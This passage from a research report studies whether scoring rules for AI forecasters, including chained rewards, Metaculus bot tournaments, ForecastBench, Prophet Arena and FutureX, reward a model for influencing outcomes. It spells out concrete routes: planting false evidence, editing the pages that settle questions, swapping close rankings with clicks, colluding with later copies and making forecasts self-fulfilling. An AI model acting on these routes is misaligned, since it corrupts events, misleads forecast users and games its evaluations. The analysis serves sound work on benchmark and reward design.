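Ordinary scoring rewards only changes to the candidate's real chance of winning. The chain also rewards postponing the debate and planting false evidence, even if neither changes any votes. The false evidence only needs to go undetected until 7 October. If it is exposed a week later, the October forecast gets the worse score.

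However, the model gains less at each link from influencing events. Raising the candidate's chance to 95% improves the September score by 0.04 in the chain, compared with 0.19 under ordinary scoring, because the chain divides the uncertainty among its links. If all the forecasts are honest and the first is p, the expected squared errors along the chain add up to p(1 − p), however many links there are. For a chain that starts at 50%, the total is 0.25, or an average of about 0.02 per link if there are 13 weekly links. A model that optimizes only its own next reward can gain only that link's share. The October forecast is still scored against the election result, so the model still has the ordinary incentive to influence that result.

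Slow influence remains a risk even when the links are short, because the chain brings its reward forward. A myopic model would otherwise have no incentive to influence an election three months away, but the chain means that an action in August that helps the candidate in November is rewarded in September, as long as the September forecast takes the effect into account. Better forecasters will account for such effects more reliably. Redwood Research acknowledges a related danger, that chained rewards might make a model more responsive to long-term manipulation by people or systems outside the developer's control.

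The TD rule itself gives no credit for influence, because it treats the next forecast as a fixed target. But Arun's scheme relies on a model that reasons about its rewards, and such a model could work out that influence would raise them without being trained to do so.

A forecaster may be able to raise its score without acting if its successor reads and trusts its forecast. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster believes an event has a 49% chance, and its successor has almost no other information and mostly copies the report. Under a log-type score, where higher is better, reporting 49% earns −0.693, but falsely reporting 99% earns −0.055, because the successor then also says about 99% and confident agreement scores higher than uncertain agreement.

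Arun leaves the scoring formula for the intermediate links open, and the choice affects how much a forecaster gains from the lie. The squared difference between two forecasts almost eliminates that gain, because it rewards agreement at 50% as much as agreement at 99%. Suppose the September forecast gives 30% weight to the August forecast and 70% weight to an honest probability of 70%. Under the squared difference, the best August forecast is still 70%, although errors are penalized only about half as much as they would be with a September forecast independent of the August one. If the developer instead applied the Brier score as though the September forecast were the event's true chance, the best August forecast would be 85%, because the forecaster would gain by influencing the September model, as it would by influencing the donors in the fundraising campaign.

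Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this incentive by choosing a later successor, who has seen much more independent evidence. Recursive forecasting uses the nearest successor, and a shorter gap between forecasts leaves less time for new evidence to arrive. Hiding the August forecast from the September model would help, since that model can look up the same public evidence itself, but this would not work if the developer had published the forecast.

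Arun also considers whether the model could learn to collude with its later copies, and is unsure how serious this would be. A copy that cares only about its own reward has little reason to help an earlier copy. For example, suppose the October forecast will be honest. A September copy that agreed to say 50% instead of 60% to help the August copy would lose 0.01 of its own reward on average. Arun thinks it would be hard for a model to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly, but easier if its forecasts had a lot of influence.

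### A forecast that starts a race

In Arun's example of such influence, several AI laboratories use recursive forecasting to coordinate when they release new systems. They ask whether their competitors will stick to cautious schedules for the next six months. The forecaster predicts that competition will make most of them speed up. Each laboratory reads this, decides that it can't be the only cautious one, and speeds up, so the forecast is accurate mainly because the laboratories believed it.

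Monthly links would not prevent this. If the laboratories changed their plans within weeks, the second forecast would confirm the first, and the model would receive its reward long before the six months ended. If they reacted more slowly, a good second forecast would still account for the expected reaction.

The chain could even reward a forecast that makes a race more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 30% forecast of a race would leave the chance at 30%, while a 90% forecast would raise it to 90%. Either forecast would match the chance of a race once published. The expected errors along the chain would add up to 0.21 after the 30% forecast but only 0.09 after the 90% forecast, so the average link would score better with the 90% forecast.

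Arun replies that self-fulfilling forecasts are a risk for any forecasting scheme, and mentions two possible remedies. One is to ask what would happen in a world without the forecaster, and the other is to build models that ignore how their predictions affect people's behaviour. Arun expects both to need changes to work in a chain.

The problem may become much harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. Developers could use it only for forecasting, but if forecasts are a month apart, a capable model would sit idle most of the time. Redwood Research advises more generally that such long-term rewards should probably not make up most of a model's incentives, because the consequences could be worse if a model learned to game them.

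## The Metaculus tournaments for AI forecasters

Recursive forecasting is still only a proposal, but AI forecasters have been competing on live questions since July 2024, when the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a tournament series for bots. These are programs that research a question and submit a forecast without human help. The series is now part of FutureEval, Metaculus's benchmark for AI forecasting. The events are undecided when the bots forecast, so a bot could improve its score by influencing one, and accurate bots win money for their makers. Whether this is a practical worry depends on who sees the forecasts and what the makers do with the results.

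### How a season works

The first tournament was a $30,000 contest with five to ten yes-or-no questions a day, each open for 24 hours. The main tournament now runs three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions per season, according to the summer announcement by Metaculus (2026). Staff write some questions for the tournament and take others from the main site. Some questions call for a number or a choice among several options. One was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

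In the Spring 2026 season, Metaculus released a question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after 90 minutes. The season had 173 bots and 327 questions, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the questions.

MiniBench is a smaller contest that restarts every two weeks, with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Software writes and resolves the questions, and Metaculus expects this to make the results a little noisier. Its main use is to give bot makers quick feedback.

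In the main tournament, only the forecast standing when a question closes counts. Metaculus converts it into a peer score, which measures the bot against all the other entrants. Against one rival, on a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is

100 × ln(p/r),

where p is the bot's probability and r is the rival's. If the question resolves no, 1 − p and 1 − r take their places. The peer score is the average over all rivals. A bot that says 80% when everyone else says 60% gets 29 points if the event happens and −69 if it doesn't. If everyone says 99%, nobody gains or loses anything.

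Metaculus ranks the bots by their total scores, so skipping questions hurts a bot's rank. In Spring 2026, one bot's average score would have placed it in the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions. Under the general rules for Metaculus competitions, payouts depend on rank and performance (Metaculus, 2025). Winners must complete a survey and provide their code or a description of the bot.

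### Hidden forecasts and public reasons

The ban on a "human in the loop" covers indirect influence as well as typing in forecasts by hand. In the rules for the first tournament, Metaculus forbade makers from letting their own opinion of a question affect the bot's forecast, or previewing the bot's answer to an open question and then adjusting the bot. Makers may improve their bots during a season and test them on closed questions. A bot may use anything that human forecasters can generally use, including public forecasts on other sites.

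Bots must give their reasons for every forecast in a comment, and in 2024 a forecast without one did not count. Metaculus hid these comments from competitors until the question closed, then made them public. It also hid the Community Prediction, the combined forecast of its users, while a question was open. The entry page for Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* shows that comments were still compulsory in Spring 2026. Metaculus compared the bots with professional forecasters that season, and neither group could see the other's forecasts.

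This kind of secrecy prevents copying but does little to stop forecasts from influencing events, because a question closes long before the event. Under the 2024 rule, a bot's reasoning about a vote two months away would become public within a day, and someone could act on it in the time left before the vote.

The competition rules address conflicts of interest by excluding the staff of Metaculus and its partners, along with their families and households. Partners include sponsors and anyone else involved in running the contest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate model credits to bot makers, and the Spring 2026 questions included whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. If Metaculus counts the donors as partners, their employees can't compete, although their models still produce many of the forecasts.

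The competition rules contain no clause against influencing the event in a question, though entrants must also accept the site's terms of use. Metaculus could still act against an entrant who did this, since it decides every resolution and can remove anyone it believes has cheated. But if it corrects a resolution after announcing the winners, its general policy is to leave the prizes unchanged. An entrant who won by planting a false figure on the page that settles a question could therefore keep the prize if the error was corrected only after the announcement and nobody traced it to them.

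### Results against professionals

The human benchmark is a team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records. In Spring 2026 they answered 99 of the bots' questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, whereas the bots had only the last 90 minutes. Metaculus chose ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on the other questions, so that no bot was chosen for being lucky on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and applied the formula above to the two teams. A negative score means the Pro Forecasters did better.

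The scores below come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The series skips the Fall 2025 season.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0, calculated from the p-value |

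A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The shortfall was about 1% in Spring 2026 and about 0.3% in Summer.

The p-value for Summer 2026 was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. The test didn't find a difference, but that doesn't show the teams are equally good. The interval allows for a human lead more than half as large as the one in Q3 2024, or a bot lead of about 6 points. The change between Spring and Summer could also easily be due to chance. The clear improvement came between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026.

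In Spring 2026, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but the total scores were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot that season. In Summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 Summer bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots. However, the professionals had far more time per question. Near-parity is also consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), which concerns a separate benchmark.

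### The Metaculus Cup, and who trained on outcomes

The Metaculus Cup is the platform's most popular tournament for humans. Bots may enter but can't win prizes. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which each search for news, give a general-purpose model a standard prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of these bots came 37th of 551 in Summer 2025, 23rd of 539 in Fall 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in Spring 2026, according to Metaculus's (2026) review of 11 of its own analyses. Many human entrants answer only a few questions, which makes these placings look better than they are. Among forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the best Spring 2026 bot came 33rd of 54.

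Specialist companies have done better. Mantic's system finished fourth in the Fall 2025 Cup. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in Spring 2026 humans came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but is cautious about such results and compares them to exhibition matches. The Fall 2026 Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

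There is little evidence that training on outcomes produced these results. Levy's entry used a model trained that way and had modest success. Mantic found that its trained version of gpt-oss-120b improved an experimental combination with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but as of May 2026 Mantic had not used that combination live. Metaculus cautions that the trained model may not have contributed to Mantic's tournament rankings.

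Most of the leading bots whose workings are known combine general-purpose models with research software. Of the makers who answered the Spring 2026 survey, the ten best-placed all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for at least part of the final forecast. GreeneiBot2, which won that season's bot tournament, runs several news and web searches in parallel, forecasts several times and combines the results. The highest-placed open-source bot, nostreambot, takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models.

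The software around the underlying models has become more important over time. One of Metaculus' simple bots won the tournament in Q1 2025 and another came second in Q2, but the best of them placed 18th in Spring 2026. In Fall 2025, the top five bots with elaborate software beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the models.

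Research software also gives a bot more ways to affect the world. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2 opens the web pages that will settle its questions, takes screenshots of them, and passes them to GPT-5 or to BrowserUse, a tool that lets a model operate a browser. Nothing suggests that it has done more than read the pages. But a working browser could let a bot act on the page that decides its score, which AlphaBet can't do with its closed archive.

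### When a bold bet beats an honest forecast

The peer score is based on the log score, so it rewards honest forecasts as long as the bot can't affect the events. Prizes that depend on rank weaken this incentive, because finishing first requires an unusually high score, which honest forecasts may rarely earn.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. Someone secretly flips a fair coin to choose between two worlds. In one, every later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads, and in the other a one-third chance. Before seeing any later flips, an honest forecaster should say 50% for each. A second forecaster bets on the first world and always says two-thirds, and a third always says one-third. The table gives their expected log scores per flip, where higher is better.

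| Forecast for heads | If the flips favour heads | If the flips favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 every time | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 every time | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 every time | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but usually comes second, whichever way the flips are biased. Over 100 flips, the forecaster who bet on heads wins if there are at least 59 heads, and the one who bet on tails wins if there are at most 41. The honest forecaster wins only if there are 42 to 58 heads, which happens about 4% of the time because the flips are biased. If the winner took a $1,000 prize, the honest forecaster would earn about $40 on average and each of the others about $480.

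In a real tournament, the result of one election could affect many other questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that must forecast the politics of 2025 in September 2024. Honest forecasts would average over the two possible presidents. A forecaster that assumed one of them would win would do badly half the time, but would have a better chance of finishing first.

A tournament that pays several places weakens the incentive to take risks but doesn't remove it. Suppose, for example, that payouts were proportional to the square of each positive total score. An honest bot that reliably scored 1,000 would earn less on average than a bold bot that scored 0 or 1,800 with equal probability. The bold bot's average score would be only 900, but its average squared score would be 62% higher than the honest bot's. Any payout that rises faster than the score rewards risk-taking to some extent.

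Several features of the Metaculus tournaments counteract this. A season has hundreds of questions on very different subjects, so no single hidden event decides most of them. Metaculus also gives some related questions less weight and allows each user only one bot that can win prizes. Without that limit, a user could enter one bot for each world in the coin example and win 96% of the time.

There is some evidence that people gamble this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said they had chosen their answers to improve their chance of winning. The researchers leave open whether language models do the same. The surveys suggest that bot makers are more cautious than bold. In Fall 2025, 38% of the prize winners capped their bots' probabilities to avoid extreme forecasts, and those who did so tended to place higher. But a cap would prevent only the crudest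 gambling, and would not affect the bold forecasters in the coin example, who never go beyond two-thirds.

Bold betting also gives forecasters a motive to influence events that honest forecasting would not. The honest forecaster in the coin example gets the same score in both worlds, and so has no reason to care which one is real. The forecaster who bet on heads scores about 2,310 points more over 100 flips, on Metaculus's scale, in the world that favors that bet than in the other. Someone who had bet a whole season's forecasts on one election result would have a similar stake in the election.

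### What moving an event would earn

Comparison with rivals changes the value of a push, because a change in the event affects everyone's score. Raising an event's chance by one percentage point changes a bot's expected peer score by

ln(p/(1 − p)) − the average of ln(r/(1 − r)) over its rivals.

If every bot says 90%, the formula gives zero. If one bot says 90% and the others say 70%, that bot's expected score rises by 1.35 points for each percentage point added to the event's probability. If a bot says 80% and the others say 90%, its expected score rises by 0.81 points for each percentage point taken off the probability, even though it expects the event to happen. Under an ordinary score, both bots would gain from making the event more likely.

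The stakes on one question are small but could change a bot's ranking. The bot at 90% with rivals at 70% would score 135 points more if the question resolved yes than if it resolved no. GreeneiBot2 won in Spring 2026 by 149 points, and only 60 points separated seventh place from eighth. Getting the question annulled could also help the same bot, by saving it from losing 110 points when the event looked certain not to happen.

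The financial incentive to influence events is weak. The main prize pool works out to roughly $100 to $170 per question, and MiniBench's to about $17. That is too little for anyone to try to change Tesla's deliveries, but editing a web page or adding a few hundred downloads to a count that decides a question would be easy enough to be worth it. In MiniBench, a program resolves the questions and might not detect the manipulation.

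The tournaments score forecasts after the event, so they clearly meet the timing condition for rewarding influence. In principle, a bot could affect events through its public comments or its research tools. The comments probably have little effect, because a reader would have to pick one bot's reasoning out of more than a hundred and then be in a position to affect the event. Forecasts published outside the tournament may matter more. For example, Preseen posts forecasts on its own site, including one for the 2026 Senate election in Michigan.

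The outcomes of some questions depend on the forecasts themselves. One Metaculus question asked whether the Community Prediction would beat a guest forecaster, the journalist Dylan Matthews, in the Summer 2026 Cup. Anyone taking part in the Cup could affect the answer by forecasting well or badly on its other questions, though one person has little effect on the Community Prediction because it is a median. In the Fall 2026 Cup, Metaculus (2026) will add $2,500 to the $5,000 prize pool if the community beats its guest, so participants also share a financial interest in the outcome.

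The main tournament at least makes it hard for a bot to change an event and then update its forecast to match. The forecast locks when the question closes, so a bot would have to act within the 90 minutes the question is open or base its forecast on a plan to act later. The platform's $7,500 Market Pulse tournament lacks this protection. Bots can win prizes there and have to keep updating their forecasts while a question is open, so a bot could act first and revise its forecast afterwards. The outcomes of its numerical questions may be hard to influence, but the scoring would reward any bot that succeeded.

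The maker and the model differ on the credit condition. The prize goes to the maker, who has a reason to want a higher score and could in principle influence an event personally. The rules ban human involvement only in the forecasts, so a person could comply fully and still edit the page that settles a question. The model gets nothing from a win, since most of the leading bots rely on GPT-5 models, whose parameters stay the same whether the bot wins or loses.

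Makers do use tournament results to redesign their bots. In Fall 2025, two-thirds of the winners checked their bots' logs or worst misses by hand, and about half of the participants found MiniBench useful for improving their bots. A maker who tries two versions and keeps the better one is selecting by score on live events, but at this scale the scores are far too noisy for selection to reliably favour bots that influence events. Judging by the confidence intervals in the Spring results, a good bot's average over 60 questions would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. For the bot that forecast 90%, raising one event's chance by 10 percentage points would improve its average by about 0.2 points.

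Live training on tournament questions would create a much stronger link. The setup would resemble FutureWorld's, but with a full set of research tools instead of a single search box. None of the leading entrants is known to train a model this way.

The Metaculus analyses report no case of a bot changing an outcome, but they measure accuracy and were not designed to detect one. The review of the 11 analyses lists misaligned incentives as a subject for research and cites earlier writing on prediction systems that interfere with the world. It also proposes products whose forecasts could affect outcomes much more directly. One is a bot that would estimate when a software team will finish each task and post the estimate where the team can see it. Metaculus warns about self-fulfilling prophecies when it describes this bot.

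## ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureX: benchmarks on unresolved questions

ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureX run continuously, whereas the Metaculus tournaments run in seasons. The three benchmarks keep giving AI forecasters new questions and update a public ranking as the answers arrive. They ask only about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training text.

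The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, and Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe its original design. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other half from data series, such as share prices or the number of riots in the Philippines.

Prophet Arena comes from the University of Chicago and takes its questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. One search agent collects news on each event, and every model receives the same news and market prices (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). The benchmark therefore tests how well models judge evidence rather than find it. Models forecast each event several times as it approaches.

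FutureX, built by ByteDance and three universities, tests agents that do their own research on the live web. Most of its questions come from templates, according to *FutureX* (2025). One template asks which car will hold a given place in the rankings of Dongchedi, a Chinese car-review site, on a given date. The agent gives an answer rather than a probability.

| | ForecastBench | Prophet Arena | FutureX |
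|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 every two weeks | 20 new events a day | About 500 a week, from 195 websites |
| Time until the answer | 7 days to 10 years for data series; varies for market questions | Varies; forecasts from the last 3 hours don't count | Up to a week |
| Information | Any tools, plus a market price for market questions | Identical news and prices for every model | The live web |
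| Score | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Brier score, calibration and betting returns | Points for a correct choice, list or number |
| Unsettled questions | Original design: market questions get a provisional score against the latest crowd forecast | No score until the event resolves | Software looks for the answer again on later days |
| Ranking | Updated nightly; new entrants wait 50 days | Updated as events resolve | Weekly |

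### Comparing models that answered different questions

Models that joined ForecastBench in 2024 and 2026 forecast different events, so a plain average of their scores would favour whichever had the easier ones. To correct for this, ForecastBench uses a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of each question, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

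For data-series questions, a statistical model splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Suppose model A averages 0.10 on questions where model C averages 0.12, and model B averages 0.18 on harder questions where C averages 0.22. A has the better (lower) raw score, but B ranks higher because it beat C by 0.04, while A beat C by only 0.02. The method depends on forecasters answering some of the same questions. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the human experts, so it could be compared with them only indirectly, using other models' scores.

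For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the figures for the superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. On 57 market questions, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596. ForecastBench then converts this to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as

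(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Always answering 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters get 75.6.

The index still rewards honest forecasts, as Kučinskas and colleagues write, but only approximately. On a single question it reduces to the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasts more extreme than the forecaster believes. Averaging the squared gaps over hundreds of questions before taking the square root makes this distortion negligible.

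Index values from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, but their index on market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026 because the average difficulty in the formula had risen by 37%.

### The July 2026 parity finding

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several models to research and forecast each question, and another to review their reasoning and produce the final probability. When each system was compared with the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of the differences is statistically significant, though only Cassi's p-value is close to what one would expect from equally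 good forecasters.

Cassi's system also became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By 11 August, it led them 76.6 to 75.6 on those questions. On a preliminary ranking that uses only data-series questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

The superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and the institute acknowledges that extrapolating from that round becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that they worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

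Another complication is that both humans and AI systems saw market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of the 122 matched them exactly. Dominus calculates that copying the price would score 70.9 on the index, and that three-quarters of the ranked entries did no better. Cassi and the superforecasters both scored higher, but after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, none of the 527 had demonstrably beaten the market price on the due date.

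The finding is therefore best read as a rough tie between the best AI systems and superforecasters working alone in 2024. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Alexander adds that conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, still need testing. The institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these about a year earlier.

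### Standings on Prophet Arena and FutureX

Yang and colleagues scored 23 models on 1,367 Prophet Arena events that resolved before 11 October 2025. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a tie within the margins of error. Several models beat the market on forecasts made long before an event, but the market did better shortly before the event, when prices reflected news faster than the models' forecasts did.

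Lightning Rod's undated page *Prediction Market Betting* reports a later ranking in which the company's own Foresight V3 model came first, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Foresight V3 was trained on real outcomes and is much smaller than the models it beat. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so the ranking is not current.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) reproduces the official FutureX ranking of 22 entrants on 17 August 2026. The paper's own research software, Branchus, running on the open model GLM-5.1, came first with an average of 53.6 out of 100. GPT-5.4 with a search tool came tenth with 44.3. The scores are low partly because open-ended questions about volatile quantities count for 40% of the total.

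### "The only benchmark that can't be hacked"

Boris Power, head of applied research at OpenAI, described Prophet Arena in these words, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*. Haifeng Xu, who leads the project, reasons that models gradually memorise the answers to any fixed test but can't memorise news that hasn't happened yet.

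A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that hasn't resolved. Using unresolved questions also removes most of the leakage that spoils tests on old questions, because no search engine can return a report of something that hasn't happened. Models can still take shortcuts such as copying the market price, which Prophet Arena also gives them.

The claim also assumes that entrants can't affect the events or how anyone records them. A forecaster that can change an event can score well on it without having memorised the outcome. The assumption is nearly true for the models that Yang and colleagues tested, because they had no tools, they output only a probability with a short explanation, and 76% of the events were about sports.

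However, the Prophet Arena website shows these forecasts and explanations to visitors while the events are still open. A visitor who reads them might trade on Kalshi and move the price towards the forecast, and the next set of prompts would include the new price. Models could wrongly treat the new price as independent confirmation of their earlier forecasts, even if the event was unaffected. Nobody has reported this happening.

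The assumption is less safe for entrants to ForecastBench's main ranking and to FutureX, which can use live web tools.

### How the design changes the exposure

The longer a question takes to resolve, the more time an action has to affect the outcome. ForecastBench's ten-year questions allow the most time, but they resolve far too late to help anyone choose the next model. Any pressure on models to influence events therefore comes mainly from questions that resolve within days or weeks.

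Automated resolution removes the human judge whom a forecaster might persuade, but software can copy a false figure from its source. FutureX's software visits the source page at up to four set times a day, and a language model extracts the answer. A false entry would only have to stay up until a successful visit. Some ForecastBench questions depend on what Wikipedia lists as a world record, and anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages. However, ForecastBench rescores data-series questions when the data change, so a forecaster would lose the benefit of a false figure once the source corrected the entry for that date.

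FutureX filters out subjective questions, including one from a prediction site about whether the question's author would finish a particular book by the end of July. The filter is meant to make answers reliable, but here it also removed a question whose outcome one person controlled.

FutureX's scoring rewards influencing uncertain events more than the Brier score does. On a question with a single correct choice, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so making the chosen answer one percentage point more likely always adds 0.01 to the expected score. Under the Brier score, an uncertain forecaster gains little or nothing from the same change. On a question that asks for a ranking of five cars, listing the right cars in the wrong order earns 0.8, and the right order earns 1. If the only mistake is the order of two neighbouring cars that are nearly level on a popularity board, a few extra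 clicks could swap them and earn the full score.

For numerical questions, the score is

1 − (error/σ)²,

with a minimum of zero, where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days. Suppose a forecast is too high by half of σ and earns 0.75. Raising the real figure by a quarter of σ increases the score to 0.94. If the figure has barely moved all week, σ is small, so a tiny change in it is enough.

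ForecastBench has a different weakness, because it uses the market price in scoring. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and someone pushes its price down to 60% on the day forecasts are due. The question now looks harder than it is, and the expected adjusted score of everyone who answered it improves by 0.2² = 0.04. The manipulator gains no advantage over rivals who answered the same question, but does gain one over the superforecasters and models from other rounds. Averaged over 250 market questions, the gain is only 0.00016. Karger and colleagues also choose actively traded questions, whose prices cost more to move.

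Keeping forecasts secret until the answer is known would prevent them from influencing events through their readers, but an agent could still influence events through its own actions. FutureX stores its agents' forecasts and scores them later, and its design does not involve publishing them before then. ForecastBench releases forecasts as research data, and because its horizons extend up to ten years, some forecasts could become public before their questions resolve.

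### Choosing the next model by its live score

Using live scores to decide which version of a model to keep can reward influence even if training does not, as in the toy task of Krueger and colleagues. If one version has a habit that happens to affect outcomes, such as submitting forms while it researches, and it scores better as a result, selecting that version also keeps the habit.

ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, adjusts for question difficulty, which removes part of this advantage. For example, a market question might have a true chance and a price of 70% on the due date, and the model might later be able to raise the chance to 95%.

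| What the model does | Expected Brier score | Market's expected Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action and reports 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Raises the chance to 95% but reports 70% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Raises the chance to 95% and reports 95% | 0.0475 | 0.11 | −0.0625 |

Under the plain Brier score, a model that acts to influence an event gains 0.10 even if its forecast stays at 70%. The adjusted score, like GRPO with a shared outcome, credits the model only if it also forecasts the effect of its action. This keeps the gain from acting alone from distorting comparisons between versions tested months apart, where the developer can't rely on a shared set of outcomes.

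The gain from influence would also have to be distinguishable from chance variation in scores. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions was 0.0047 on the adjusted scale. To gain that much through influence, a model would have to shift 19 of a round's 250 market questions by 25 points each. The confidence interval for Cassi's score implies a standard error of about 0.009, nearly twice that lead. A developer who picks the best of several similar versions is therefore selecting mostly for luck. Influence would seriously affect the choice only if it were common or if selection continued over many rounds.

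*FutureX* presents its one-week wait as a safeguard, because developers can't tune their agents to scores they haven't seen. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) treats the same kind of wait as a drawback, because each improvement takes days or weeks to test. Rankings can still change quickly. MiroMind reports that its Miroflow agent rose from sixth on FutureX in August to first in September, and such results are useful publicity.

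Some agents now do part of the selecting themselves by revising their methods after seeing their results. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) includes such agents in its FutureX tests. They receive feedback from the previous week's resolved questions, and the researchers then freeze them while they forecast the scored week, so they keep what they learned but cannot learn more during the test. An agent that can read its own log could also connect one action with one outcome, which a developer comparing average scores could not do. If it noted that a figure had changed after it submitted a form, it could try the same thing on the next question.

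## Which real questions a published forecast could move

The benchmarks and training sets described so far mix questions about the weather with questions about elections, share prices and the wording of speeches. A chief executive could easily see a forecast of what they will say, whereas no forecast can change tomorrow's temperature. Whether a forecast could affect the outcome depends on who decides that outcome and whether they would see the forecast and act differently because of it. It also depends on how close the result is likely to come to the threshold in the question, and on who records the result.

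| Question | Who decides | Would a forecast change their choice? | How close is the threshold? | Who records the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will London's highest temperature on 16 February be 37–38°F? | Nobody | No | Often within a degree | A weather station |
| Will Southampton win on 25 February 2025? | The players and coaches | Hardly, as they already want to win | Often one goal | The league |
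| Will a chief executive say "Web3" on an earnings call? | One speaker | Possibly, as saying it costs nothing | One word | A recording or transcript |
| Will Donald Trump say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference? | One speaker, and the reporters asking questions | Probably not | One or two mentions, if the count nears 20 | Whoever counts |
| Will Apple launch an iPhone SE on 19 February? | The company | Unlikely so close to the date | One day | The company's announcement |
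| Will a given candidate win an election? | The voters | For a few of them | From a handful of votes to millions | Election officials |
| Will a share or cryptocurrency close above a given price? | Traders | Yes, for some | Often a fraction of 1% | An exchange or price feed |
| Will a laboratory's next model score above 80% on a coding test? | The laboratory's staff | Possibly, if they treat it as a target | Often a point or two | The laboratory or an outside tester |

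The questions about London, Southampton, "Ukraine" and the iPhone come from the Polymarket data that Turtel and colleagues used. The last question, about a laboratory's test score, is made up, but it may be the one whose outcome the people involved can influence most. The staff can put in more work if a result falls just short, and they often choose the test settings and report the score themselves.

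Influence can take four forms. People may act on a forecast and so help make it true, or they may act to prevent what it predicts. A forecast may also move a market price, which determines the answer when the question is about that price. Finally, somebody may interfere with the measurement, or with the person who records it, without changing the event itself.

### How close the threshold is

Most influence is weak, so it changes the answer only when the result is close. Suppose polls put a candidate ahead, and the error in that lead has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table shows the effect of adding one point to the lead after a forecaster has honestly reported the candidate's original chance of winning.

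| Lead in the polls | Chance of winning | Rise in the chance from one more point of lead | Improvement in the expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 7.9 points | 0 |
| 2 points | 66% | 7.0 points | 0.022 |
| 4 points | 79% | 5.3 points | 0.031 |
| 6 points | 88% | 3.4 points | 0.026 |
| 10 points | 98% | 0.9 points | 0.008 |

The incentive to influence a race is strongest when there is a moderate favourite, with around an 80% chance of winning. A tied race is the easiest to influence, but a forecaster who has said 50% gains nothing from doing so. In a landslide, a confident forecaster would gain more from each point of change in the probability, but the probability barely moves.

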